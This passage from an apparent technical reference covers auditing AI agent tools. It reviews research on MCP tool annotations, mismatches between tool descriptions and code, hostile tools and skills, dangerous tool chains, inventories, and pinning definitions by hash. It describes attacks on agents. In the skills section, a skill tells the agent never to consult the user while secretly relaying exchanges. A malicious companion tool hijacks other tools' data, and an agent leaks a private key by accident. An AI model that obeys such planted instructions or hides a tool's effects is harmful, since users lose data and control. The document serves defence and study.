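Many servers provide no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 195 servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. Every server that offered tools had annotated either all of them or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found at least one hint on 74.0% of 98,291 tools, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of those tools and set all four hints on each. Without that publisher, the share was 52.8%. Servers declared a destructive operation for only 3.1% of all the tools. The share that can destroy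 data may be much higher, since the study recorded what servers declared and did not call any tools.

Marking a tool as destructive often has no effect, even when the label is accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced an ordinary MCP call through 41 open-source hosts, the applications and development kits that connect models to servers. The label changed nothing in 39 of them. Seven of those 39 asked the user before ordinary calls anyway, and the other 32 had no approval step by default.

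A false claim of safety can do more harm because it can let a destructive tool run without approval. VS Code normally asks before an MCP call, but not if the tool is marked read-only, and Codex CLI also uses hints to decide when to ask. Yao and colleagues found destructive tools whose hints marked them as safe. They calculated that if every host skipped approval only for tools marked read-only or non-destructive, the call would still run without approval in 5.4% of the pairings of a host with a destructive tool. The figure rose to at least 10.6% when they included tools that their first search had missed. Some of those hints may be correct, because the language models that classified the tools counted some reversible actions as destructive.

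### Seven ways for a description to be wrong

Shi and colleagues, of Fudan University, studied the rest of the definition. They use the term "description-code inconsistency" for a mismatch between what a tool's definition conveys and what its code does. Their "description" includes the name and the input schema, so it means what this reference calls the tool definition.

The researchers separate a tool's function, written Φ, from its effects on the surrounding system, written Ψ. For each they compare what the definition claims with what the code actually does. A tool is inconsistent if

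```text
Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act   or   Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

The first condition is met when the definition claims a function that the code lacks, or the code has a function that the definition does not claim. The second is met when the code has at least one effect that the definition does not disclose. A definition is therefore inconsistent if it advertises a missing function, but not if it warns of an effect that never occurs.

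The researchers divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with variations on a file-search tool:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
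| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Gives every user of the machine full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

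The first four subtypes concern the tool's function, and the last three concern its side effects. Under this scheme, the original `read_file` has undeclared functionality because it also reads files outside the folder named in its description.

A tool can have more than one fault. The tool that also searches cloud storage, for example, presumably sends the query to another company, which could also count as data leakage. The researchers assigned each tool to one main subtype when calculating their totals.

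### How DCIChecker compares a definition with the code

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to find inconsistencies in thousands of tools. It first collects the code that a tool runs, which may be spread over many files. It starts from the function registered as the tool and follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It leaves out routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic. It separately lists sensitive calls, including network requests, file deletions and attempts to read passwords from the program's environment, and records fixed arguments such as web addresses.

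The researchers chose three levels because few tools need more. Of the calls they found at that depth, only 4.7% led to further functions in the same project. Another 43.3% led to outside libraries, whose code DCIChecker doesn't read, so it could miss an undisclosed effect inside a library if the call isn't on its list of sensitive calls.

DCIChecker then gives the definition and the collected code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two separate prompts. The direct prompt asks whether the definition and code are consistent, and the reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent. It uses both because models tend to go along with a question's framing. Both prompts also require the model to name the subtype of any fault it finds.

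If both answers carry the same label, DCIChecker accepts that label. If the labels differ, DCIChecker sends the model a third prompt containing the code, the definition and both sets of reasons, and the model makes a final decision. DCIChecker sends this prompt even when both answers report a fault but name different subtypes.

The framing of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers checked 400 real tools by hand and found 197 inconsistent ones. The direct prompt alone caught 47.21% of these. The reverse prompt caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. DCIChecker needed the third prompt to settle 153 of the 400 cases. With it, DCIChecker caught 97.46% of the inconsistent tools, and 4% of the tools it flagged were consistent. An auditor who only asks a model to confirm that a description is accurate may therefore miss many faults.

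### One tool in nine

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It could not compare the 2,170 tools that had no description, which left 17,030. It flagged 1,907 of these as inconsistent, or 11.20% of the tools it compared and 9.93% of all the tools it extracted. The inconsistent tools were spread across 775 servers, 35.00% of the total.

Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of the sample but had 60.30% of the cases of inconsistency. When a server had several cases, about two thirds of them shared one subtype, perhaps because its developers had reused a template or repeated a habit. An auditor who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to read the others on the same server closely.

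Overclaiming was the most common fault, at 35.40% of cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many developers describe what they hope a tool will do. Faults of function, including overclaiming, made up 75.2% of cases. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in the remaining 24.8%, which is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those compared.

### How many inconsistent tools did DCIChecker miss?

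The 97.46% figure is DCIChecker's recall, the share of truly inconsistent tools that it catches. It probably overstates recall across all 17,030 tools. The researchers drew 200 test cases from the tools DCIChecker had flagged and 200 from those it had passed, but in the full collection it passed almost eight tools for every one it flagged. A small error rate among the passed tools would therefore lower recall far more in the full collection than in the test.

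The hand check found that 8 of the 200 flagged tools were actually consistent and that 5 of the 200 passed tools were actually inconsistent. Applying those rates to the full collection gives a rough correction:

| | Flagged by DCIChecker | Passed by DCIChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the full collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools checked by hand | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools found by hand | 192 | 5 |
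| Estimated inconsistent tools in the full collection | 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831 | 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378 |

The estimated total is 1,831 + 378 = 2,209 inconsistent tools. Recall is then about 83% (1,831 / 2,209), and the share of inconsistent tools is about 13% (2,209 / 17,030) instead of 11.20%.

These corrected figures are this reference's estimate, not the researchers', and they depend on only five missed tools in a sample of 200 passed tools. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate among passed tools is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put recall between roughly 68% and 94%. The correction doesn't affect the rate of false alarms, which depends only on the flagged tools.

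### Why other scanners find less

Shi and colleagues also ran five other detectors on the 197 inconsistent tools and on 280 artificial ones, 40 for each subtype. They made the artificial ones by taking 280 tools with accurate descriptions, having a language model write faulty versions, and picking the best by hand.

| Detector | What it looks for | Artificial tools caught (of 280) | Real tools caught (of 197) |
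|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Description-code inconsistency | 263 | 192 |
| MCPDiff | Undocumented functions | 112 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | Risks in agents and MCP servers | 69 | 50 |
| Bandit | Insecure Python code | 58 | 34 |
| Semgrep | Insecure code in many languages | 12 | 5 |
| MCP-Shield | Risks in MCP servers | 8 | 21 |

The column for real tools favours DCIChecker. Of the 197 tools, 192 were included because DCIChecker had flagged them, so the selection almost determined its score. The set was unlikely to include faults that only another scanner would detect.

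The artificial set is a fairer test, though its faults follow the same seven subtypes that DCIChecker's prompts list. DCIChecker still caught more than twice as many faults as its nearest rival. It did worst on ambiguous descriptions, where it caught 26 of 40. The researchers had to rebuild MCPDiff from its published description, so the original might have scored differently. They also counted only the faults each rival caught, not its false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every tool would have scored perfectly.

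Most of the competing methods were designed for a different purpose. Bandit caught 31 of the 40 artificial data leaks, probably because leaks involve the kind of calls it looks for, but it caught only 2 of the 40 tools that used excessive resources. A clean report from a security scanner may be correct about the code but still reveal very little about whether the descriptions are accurate.

### Undeclared behaviour in whole servers and skills

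MCPDiff comes from an earlier and larger study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to 10,240 MCP servers. MCPDiff follows function calls through the code, uses a language model to summarise what they do, and measures how much of that appears in the project's README and manifest files. In 1,393 servers, or 13.6%, the files covered less than 80% of what the code did. The similarity to the 13% estimated above is a coincidence, since that figure counts tools rather than servers.

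The README matters to a person deciding whether to install a server, but the model normally reads the tool definitions instead. Li and colleagues report that the documentation of longport-mcp, a server for a stock-trading service, left out functions that submit and cancel orders. If those functions have accurate tool definitions, the omission misleads only the person who installed the server. Another of their cases, mcpx-py, contains an undocumented function that can shut down any process on the machine. The study doesn't establish whether a model can call that function, and if no tool uses it, it adds nothing to the effects a model can cause.

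The share of servers with complete documentation fell from 53.5% among projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. The worst mismatches became rarer with popularity, however, and none of the 19 most popular projects had one. Li and colleagues ignored functions that a README advertises but the code lacks, so their figures exclude the fault that DCIChecker found most often. *SkillConsist* (2026), which evaluates another detector on 633 human-reviewed agent skills, counts mismatches in both directions.

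An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user adds to an agent. Once the agent loads it, the skill can use whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has. A skill can include a list named `allowed-tools`. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), this is an optional list of tools that the skill's author has approved in advance. In at least one major agent, the list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available, so an auditor who read it as a limit or a full inventory would be misled.

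*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's public registry, using a fixed list of 29 capabilities that covered areas such as files, network connections and credentials. A program and a language model identified which of these each skill declared in its metadata and which appeared in its code or instructions. The two sets differed in 80.0% of skills.

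The 80.0% figure is far above DCIChecker's 11.20%, but the two studies set different thresholds. A skill is a whole package, and it is counted if its metadata omits even one capability. DCIChecker judged one tool at a time and told the model to ignore trivial differences when settling disagreements. The 80.0% figure is better evidence that metadata is a poor inventory of a skill's capabilities than that most skills are dangerous.

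### Mistakes, hidden effects and deception

Many mismatches do no harm beyond wasting time. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Process some data" that only put two values into a fixed sentence. Another was supposed to give local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. An agent that chooses either tool will probably fail at its task, and the user will notice. An undeclared effect can be just as minor, as when a tool that looks up a user's profile also records the time of the visit.

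Other mismatches take a decision away from the user. One tool was described as converting local PDF files to text, but its code uploaded each file to an outside service. A person might be willing to convert a confidential contract locally but refuse to upload it. Another tool, which was only meant to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. Neither effect would appear in the tool's definition or in a log that recorded only its name and arguments.

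The seven subtypes do not separate harmless cases from dangerous ones. Overclaiming usually means that a feature is missing, which can be serious when the feature is a safeguard. For example, a tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange was described as requiring the user's explicit approval first, but its code placed the order without asking. A company that relied on the description might not have added its own approval step. An auditor should therefore start with claims about safety, such as "read-only", "local" or "requires confirmation", and find the code that makes each one true.

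It is harder to tell whether a mismatch is deliberate. The order tool's developer may have planned the approval step and never written it, or may have wanted people to believe in a check that did not exist. The code would look the same in both cases, so Shi and colleagues avoid accusing individual developers.

Wu and colleagues tried to classify the intent behind 163,754 deviations using rules and a language model, and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. These are percentages of deviations, not skills, and one malicious skill can have many deviations. They also predicted that 5.0% of skills contained a multi-step attack. These findings are judgments based on package contents, not confirmed attacks.

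A skill that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it to an outside address is harder to explain as an oversight than one that reads a file and writes another without declaring it. Wu and colleagues classed only 8% of the undeclared read-and-write cases as adversarial. They also describe a skill presented as a messaging integration. Its metadata contained instructions to use it for every question and never consult the user, while other instructions quietly sent each exchange through a background script. The instruction not to consult the user makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

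The developer's intent affects how a company should respond to an undisclosed upload. A developer who forgot to mention the upload can correct the description, but one who hid it has given the company reason to remove the server and check which files have already been sent. The files have been uploaded in either case, so the company may need to trace them before it knows whether the omission was deliberate.

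Correcting the description may not be enough, even when the mistake was honest. If the PDF tool's description mentioned the upload, it would match what the tool does, but the tool would still be unsuitable for confidential contracts. OpenAI's sample `code_exec` tool runs Python, as its definition says, but that doesn't make it suitable for every use. Few descriptions help with judging whether a tool is safe to use. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classed only 7.00% of the tool descriptions it examined as security-aware.

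Comparing a tool's description with its code could also catch some deliberate attacks that don't change the tool's definition. One line of code made postmark-mcp copy every email to the package's author, an undisclosed data flow that fits the data-leakage subtype. To catch it, someone would have had to repeat the comparison on version 1.0.16. They would also have needed a different program, because DCIChecker analyzes only Python and the package was written in JavaScript.

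## How do organisations list what their agents can reach?

Even an accurate description covers only one tool. A company with dozens of agents also needs to know which agents it has, which tools each one can call, and what those tools can do together. Companies have long kept inventories of ordinary software, and in 2026 several governments published advice on keeping them for AI systems. The advice is voluntary and spread over several documents, but it supports a four-step process: finding the agents, recording what each can use, comparing that record with what the developers intended, and repeating this after changes.

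### Finding the agents and their components

The natural starting point is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It came out on 30 April, according to a press release from one of the five, the NSA (2026).

The agencies advise organisations to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, keep a registry of those identities, and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry. This helps keep the registry complete, because an unregistered agent stops working and its owner has to register it. It doesn't help with an assistant that an employee installs on her laptop and runs under her own account, because other systems can't distinguish the assistant from the employee. Agents can also start other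 agents to handle part of a task, and the agencies warn that operators may not see this happen.

The next step is to find each agent's framework and version. The agencies recommend a registry of third-party components and refer buyers to guidance on the software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines an SBOM as a nested inventory of the elements in a piece of software, which means it can list a program's libraries and the libraries those depend on. When Microsoft announced the flaw in Semantic Kernel's download function, a company with an SBOM for every agent could have searched for Semantic Kernel .NET versions below 1.71.0 without asking each team. The agencies cite the 2025 edition of the SBOM guidance, but a newer one, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials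 (SBOM)*, came out on 29 July 2026.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), CISA argued in 2023 that AI models are software and belong in software bills of materials (SBOMs) along with their data. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". For the system as a whole, these include its components, version, the data flows between components, and the outside services it uses. The SBOM should also give the date it was last updated and the stage of development at which it was generated.

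The data flows help to map an agent's network routes, but the G7's system-level elements don't include a tool's parameters or the permissions it runs with. An SBOM could name the file assistant's MCP server and every library in it without showing that the model can delete files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the working group considers an SBOM for AI "not sufficient" by itself and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. These would catch an outdated framework, but not a stray annotation in the company's own code.

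OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, also supports open-source tools for producing bills of materials for AI through its *AIBOM Generator Initiative*. According to SC Media, its generator covers models hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so it documents the model and not the tools around it. OWASP's 2026 report on agent security is closer to what an auditor needs. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* lists agents with more access than their job requires and the misuse of legitimate tools among the report's risk areas. An auditor can turn these into questions about each tool, but still has to decide how to record the answers.

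| Guidance | What it covers | What an organisation must work out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| The six agencies' guidance on agents | Agents, their identities and roles, outside components, approved tools and versions | The format of the record, the parameters, and how often to check |
| G7 elements for an SBOM for AI | Components, versions, data flows and outside services | What a model can do with each tool |
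| OWASP's generator | Models hosted on Hugging Face | The agent's tools and permissions |
| OWASP's report on agent security | Kinds of risk to look for | Which of them apply to a particular agent |

### Recording what each agent can use

The six agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. They do not ask for a list of parameters, although the Semantic Kernel flaws show why one is necessary. An inventory that listed only "downloads files from the sandbox" would not have revealed that the model could choose where on the host to save them.

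Since the guidance doesn't include a template, each organisation has to design its own record. An entry for the file assistant's `read_file`, after the repair that confined it to the project folder, could look like this:

```yaml
agent: file-assistant
owner: research team
tool: read_file
code: files.py, in the project
parameters:
  path: any string, but load_text rejects paths outside /srv/project
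  max_lines: integer, default 200
advertised: yes
dispatchable: yes
runs_as: file-assistant account
credentials: none
network_routes: none
effects: reads any text file in /srv/project
intended: yes
last_checked: 1 December 2026, on the running agent
```

The account and credentials belong in the inventory entry because the same tool can do more under a more powerful account. The agencies illustrate this with an invented procurement agent. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all that access. An inventory that listed only tool names would have made the minor tool look low risk.

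Next, the organisation compares the record with the intended set. It should write down the intended set before looking at what the agent has, because a team that starts from the existing list will probably find a reason for everything on it. The comparison has to check for missing tools as well as unwanted ones, since the file assistant had both.

The agencies advise regular audits for drift in agents' identities and privileges, and new evaluations when tools, models or access change. They don't say how often to audit. A new tool, a framework upgrade or a broader credential is a clear reason to repeat the work, but the work also needs a schedule because some changes happen without anyone in the organisation making them.

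### Code, configuration and the running agent

An auditor can fill in such a record from the agent's source code, its configuration files, or the list of tools that the running agent sends to its model, but none of these sources is complete.

| Source | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Functions in the project, checks on their arguments, stray annotations | Code on other companies' servers, definitions that arrive while the agent runs |
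| Configuration | Connected MCP servers, the commands that start them, credentials | The tools inside each server, functions that the project registers in code |
| List from a running agent | The definitions the model received | Unadvertised tools that the framework will still run, tools that load later, tools for other users |

Source code can be misleading even when all of it is available. Developers often import tools in bundles. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LangChain's Gmail toolkit, which adds five tools through one method call. An auditor who searched only the project's own files might never see their names. The paper also shows that a tool can have a harmless description in its code, then replace it with one from a remote server once the agent is running.

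Configuration files are the easiest source to collect automatically. agent-bom, a small open-source project, searches a computer for agent configurations, lists the software packages they depend on and writes an SBOM in either of two standard formats, according to its entry on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. The output lists agents, servers, credentials and tools, according to the project's page on PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. Because the inventory starts from configuration files, it may miss an agent written as an ordinary program with its tools defined in the code.

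A list taken from the running agent, ideally from the request the framework sends to the model, is the best evidence of what the model was offered. That request includes tools the model's provider runs, such as web search, which an MCP server's list would leave out. But it includes only advertised tools. To find hidden ones, like the Kubernetes server's deletion tool, an auditor also has to read the lookup code or check on a test copy that the framework refuses a tool it hasn't advertised.

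Some agents load tools only when a task needs them, so one captured list is incomplete. If a finance agent loads a payment tool only for the year-end accounts, a list captured in June won't include it. Collecting the lists from every request over several months would help, but would still miss any tool that no task has yet required. To account for those tools, the auditor has to check the code and configuration to see where the agent can load tools from. If it can load them from a public registry, nobody can write a complete list in advance, and the auditor should record that.

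### Inferring capabilities with mcp-sec-audit

The effects field is the hardest to fill in, because someone has to work out what each tool's code can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that produces a first draft of that field.

The program's static analysis searches the server's code and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns, each linked to a capability. If the code contains `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts other programs, the program records that the server can run commands. If the code opens a file for writing, it records that the server can write files. The program then combines its findings into a risk score out of 100 and suggests precautions, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

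Its dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container and calls the tools with hostile test arguments. A monitor in the operating system records which files the server opens, which programs it starts and which connections it makes.

The researchers first tried the static analysis on a tool they had written, and it found all three capabilities they had put in it. They then ran it on 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions, and it flagged 367 (74.7%). They also report a 100% detection rate, but only for the samples that contained an explicit sign of a capability.

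Their last test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| | Python servers flagged | JavaScript servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Dynamic analysis | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The static analysis doesn't support JavaScript, so it scored all seven JavaScript servers zero. Treating those zeros as a sign of safety would have been a serious mistake, so an inventory should distinguish "nothing found" from "not examined".

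The perfect result for the dynamic analysis is limited evidence that it detects flaws. Five servers with different flaws, from outdated packages to a misleading name, all received exactly 60.7 points. The monitor may have responded to something the servers had in common, such as the way they start, rather than to their flaws. Huang and colleagues tested no harmless servers, so the program's false alarm rate is unknown.

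The researchers suggest that a company could automatically block new code that mcp-sec-audit rates as a "critical" risk. But every MCPTox sample was an attack, and the program rated 92.3% of them low and the rest medium. It rated none of the nine vulnerable servers above high, so this rule would have let all the samples and servers through. The list of capabilities is more useful than the score, because a person can compare it with what the tool is supposed to do.

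Keywords can show that a tool uses the network, but not what it sends. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) follow the data through the tool's code. Their program writes a "synopsis" of each tool, listing the inputs that can influence a file or a network connection. They tested it on a file-writing tool after adding undisclosed usage statistics to it. The synopsis showed that the text the tool was supposed to save also affected something it sent over the network.

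That is close to what an inventory needs, but the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The researchers expect Python and JavaScript to be considerably harder. Their analysis cannot examine what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services, so it has to assume the worst about them. In a small trial with three scenarios, rules based on the synopses alone blocked all three unwanted actions but also one of the three legitimate ones.

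### Why a list of tools is not a list of effects

Suppose the file assistant gets another tool, `send_message`, to email colleagues when a report is ready. The inventory now lists `read_file` as reading text files in the project folder and `send_message` as sending text to an email address. Both entries are correct, but neither shows that the assistant can use the two tools together to email any text file in the folder to anyone.

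An attacker could cause this through prompt injection, but it can also happen by accident. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to copy a settings file from another project and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. If the settings file contains a private key, the agent publishes the key. The researchers saw Claude 4.5 Haiku do this with two tools that were working correctly, one that copied files and one that ran Git, the program developers use to share code.

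Reviewing every combination of tools by hand soon becomes impractical. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, which is 56 for the file assistant's current 8 tools and 2,450 for 50 tools. With 50 tools, there are also 117,600 ordered sequences of three different tools. It is much quicker to label each tool once, according to whether it reads private data, takes in text from strangers or sends data out. Any agent whose tools cover all three has Willison's "lethal trifecta" and needs a closer look. A small change may be enough to fix the problem. For example, if `send_message` accepts only the company's own addresses, the assistant can still announce reports but can no longer email files to outsiders.

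In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) automated the search for dangerous combinations of tools. They tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools in total, with GPT-5.1 as the model.

The ChainFuzzer program starts with the tools that can do the most damage, such as those that run commands, query databases or request web addresses. It keeps only those whose input can influence the dangerous operation, which left 199 tools. It then works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach them, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards tool chains that no realistic task would involve. This left 2,388 candidate chains, about 119 per application.

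A chain that looks possible in the code may never occur in practice. ChainFuzzer therefore writes a request for the agent, watches which tools the agent calls, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. It managed this for 2,213 chains, then put hostile test data into them and checked whether the data affected the dangerous operation at the end of each.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) needed several tools, so testing each tool separately would have missed them. The researchers also checked 200 of the candidate chains by hand and found that every link was genuine in 183 of them.

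The severity of the 365 cases depends on who uses the agent. In 225 of them, the hostile data came from the user, which is an attack if a company runs the agent for the public, but not if the agent's owner is its only user. The other 140 began with outside material, such as a web page, and could affect either kind of agent. The largest group, with 121 cases, involved running commands. ChainFuzzer counted a success in this group whenever hostile data reached the function that runs commands, but some of these agents may have a terminal tool so that users can do exactly that.

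The total also omits some dangers, because ChainFuzzer looks for five kinds of dangerous operation. Emailing a private file is not one of them, so ChainFuzzer would not have reported the combination of `read_file` and `send_message`.

### One hostile tool among honest ones

Wu and colleagues assumed that none of the tools were malicious. In *Les Dissonances*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Li and colleagues asked what one malicious tool could do to the others in the same agent. Because a model chooses tools largely by their descriptions, an attacker can describe a malicious tool as useful just before or after another tool. The model may then call the malicious tool at that point and pass it the other tool's data, even if the malicious tool has no access to that data on its own.

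The researchers collected 281 tools from the public collections of LangChain and another framework, LlamaIndex. They left out tools that needed a paid account or a complicated setup, which left 66 they could run. For each one, their program Chord created a hostile companion tool. It then gave an agent based on GPT-4o five tasks with the companion placed before the tool being tested and five with it placed after.

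| What the hostile tool achieved | Tools affected, out of 66 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called it alongside the target | 50 | 76% |
| It received data connected with the target | 48 | 73% |
| It changed the target's input or results | 45 | 68% |

The paper's introduction describes the last two percentages as shares of the 50 tools in the first row, but the counts show they are shares of all 66.

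A tool counted as affected if the attack worked in even one of five rounds, which is a low bar, but many results were well above it. When the hostile companion was designed to run before the target, the agent called it in all five rounds for more than half of the affected LangChain tools. Four existing defences made little consistent difference when the researchers tried them on a sample of ten targets.

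GPT-4o is now an old model, and the study cannot show how current ones would behave. The study's comparison with two other models isn't reassuring, though. Hostile tools designed to run first succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. The researchers found that Llama 4 Scout often misunderstood how the tools depended on one another, so its rate was lower partly because it was worse at using tools.

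The attack requires a hostile tool that someone has already added to the agent, and the 50 affected tools need not contain any mistake. A new tool can therefore change what the existing ones expose. When a company adds a tool that claims to check or prepare data for others, the auditor has to review both its inventory entry and what the agent's other tools could pass to it. Importing tools in bundles makes this harder, since a developer who wants one tool may add several that nobody has examined.

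### Are inventories out of date as soon as they are finished?

An inventory can be wrong within a day because developers add tools, outside servers publish updates, and some agents load definitions mid-task. The six agencies warn that agents may gain access beyond their intended privileges when an allow list is incomplete or outdated. A manager who trusts an old inventory may take more risks than one who knows there is no inventory.

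This is a good reason not to treat an inventory as proof of what an agent can do today, but a weaker reason not to make one, because a team can't recognise a change without a record of what was there before. If `copy_file` appears in the file assistant's list on a Tuesday, a developer who sees only that list has no reason to notice it, but comparing it with Monday's list shows that `copy_file` is the one new line. Most of a record probably also stays accurate for longer than a day, judging by the slow turnover Bharti measured in the MCP registry.

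Comparing tools with a baseline won't reveal problems the team missed when it reviewed the baseline. If `copy_file` was already on the team's first list, no later comparison will flag it. The same is true of a description that was inaccurate from the start. Comparisons will also miss a change made only in the code, like the one in postmark-mcp.

How often to update each part of the record depends on how much work it takes. A program can capture the advertised list at every release, or every day, and storing a hash of each definition makes the comparison quick. Looking for dangerous combinations of tools is slower. ChainFuzzer needed an average of 3.4 hours and about six million tokens of model use per application, which is reasonable after a new tool or a major update but not before every task. A person still has to decide whether a new tool belongs in the intended set.

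Outdated inventories are also worth keeping, with their dates, because they show how long each agent ran a particular version of a tool. A company needs that history, which a current inventory lacks, when a flaw like the one in Semantic Kernel's search tool is found.

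## What do pinned and signed tool definitions prove?

An inventory that stores a hash of every tool definition can speed up the next audit. It also lets a program compare hashes whenever an agent fetches its tools and hold back a changed definition before the model reads it, which developers call pinning. A pin proves only that a definition matches an earlier copy. Signatures can prove who published a tool, and hardware attestation can prove which program a machine loaded, but a malicious tool can pass all of these checks.

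### From a definition to a hash

A hash function turns text of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, which programs often write as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

A server may send the same definition twice with its fields in a different order, which would change the hash for no good reason. The program therefore puts the definition into a standard form first, by sorting the fields and removing optional spaces:

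```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(definition):
    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

When someone approves the tool, the program stores this value. At each later fetch it computes the value again and compares the two. Suppose that an update to the file assistant's `read_file` adds an optional parameter, `copy_to`, and leaves the description alone. The relevant part of the standard form changes like this:

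```text
Approved: "properties":{"max_lines":{"default":200,"type":"integer"},"path":{"type":"string"}}
Now:      "properties":{"copy_to":{"type":"string"},"max_lines":{"default":200,"type":"integer"},"path":{"type":"string"}}
```

The new text is 28 characters longer, and its hash is completely different. The program can now block the tool or ask someone to approve the new definition. It needs a stored copy of the old definition to show that person what changed, because nobody can recover the text from a hash.

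### Which fields to include

A program that hashed only the tool's name and description would have missed `copy_to`. In the hardened-mcp-server project, jkelly-dev1 tried 20 ways of pinning a definition on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones. Hashing only the name and description, which the approval dialog displayed, caught one of the eight harmful changes when the program ignored spacing and invisible characters. Hashing everything the server sent caught seven. The eighth changed a schema stored at another web address, so the definition the server sent stayed the same.

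Ignoring spacing and invisible characters prevented a false alarm about extra spaces, but it also hid a harmful change that used invisible characters to display a description in a different order from the one the model reads. Sorting the fields did not hide any harmful changes. One developer chose these eight changes, so the counts don't show what share of real attacks each method would catch.

Published code varies in which parts of a tool definition it hashes. The sample code from FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, hashes a tool's key and input schema. That would catch `copy_to` but miss the reworded description in Microsoft's invoice attack, unless the developer added the description to the hash. Vercel's AI SDK, a JavaScript library for building AI applications, hashes the description, input schema and title, according to source code reproduced by the security company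 Socket. The hash omits the hints about a tool's behaviour, so a tool that deletes files could gain a read-only hint without changing its hash.

### What happens when the hashes differ

Vercel added its two drift functions in July 2026, in version 7.0.19. One computes the hashes, and the other compares two sets of them and lists the added, removed and changed tools. The application has to store the approved hashes and decide what to do about a difference. If it only logs a change, the model will still receive the new definition.

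Developers can also copy the definitions into their own code, as Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers* recommends. The model then reads the developer's copy, even if the server changes its definitions. Calls still go to the original server, so copying fixes the definitions' wording but not the code that runs.

DataStax, a database company, keeps its hashes in a lockfile stored alongside the project's code. DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a program that requests the definitions from the company's own MCP server and from a list of trusted outside servers, without running any of their tools. If a definition has changed, the automated check on the project fails. A developer who intended the change updates the lockfile, and a colleague can see in code review which definitions changed.

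The check also runs once a week to catch changes on outside servers. A change there could go unnoticed for several days, and a failed check doesn't by itself disconnect an agent that is already running.

An adapter placed between the client and its servers can act sooner. *Tool Definition Pinning*, the documentation for one such adapter, describes using the first list of tools the client receives in each session as a baseline. If a later list differs, the adapter can add a warning, refuse the request, or hide only the affected tools so that most of the agent keeps working while someone investigates.

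### Routine updates and the first copy

Most alarms will probably have innocent causes. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* attributes false alarms mainly to a company's own developers and to package updates, such as a new server version that rewords three descriptions. This fits the maintenance histories Liu and colleagues collected.

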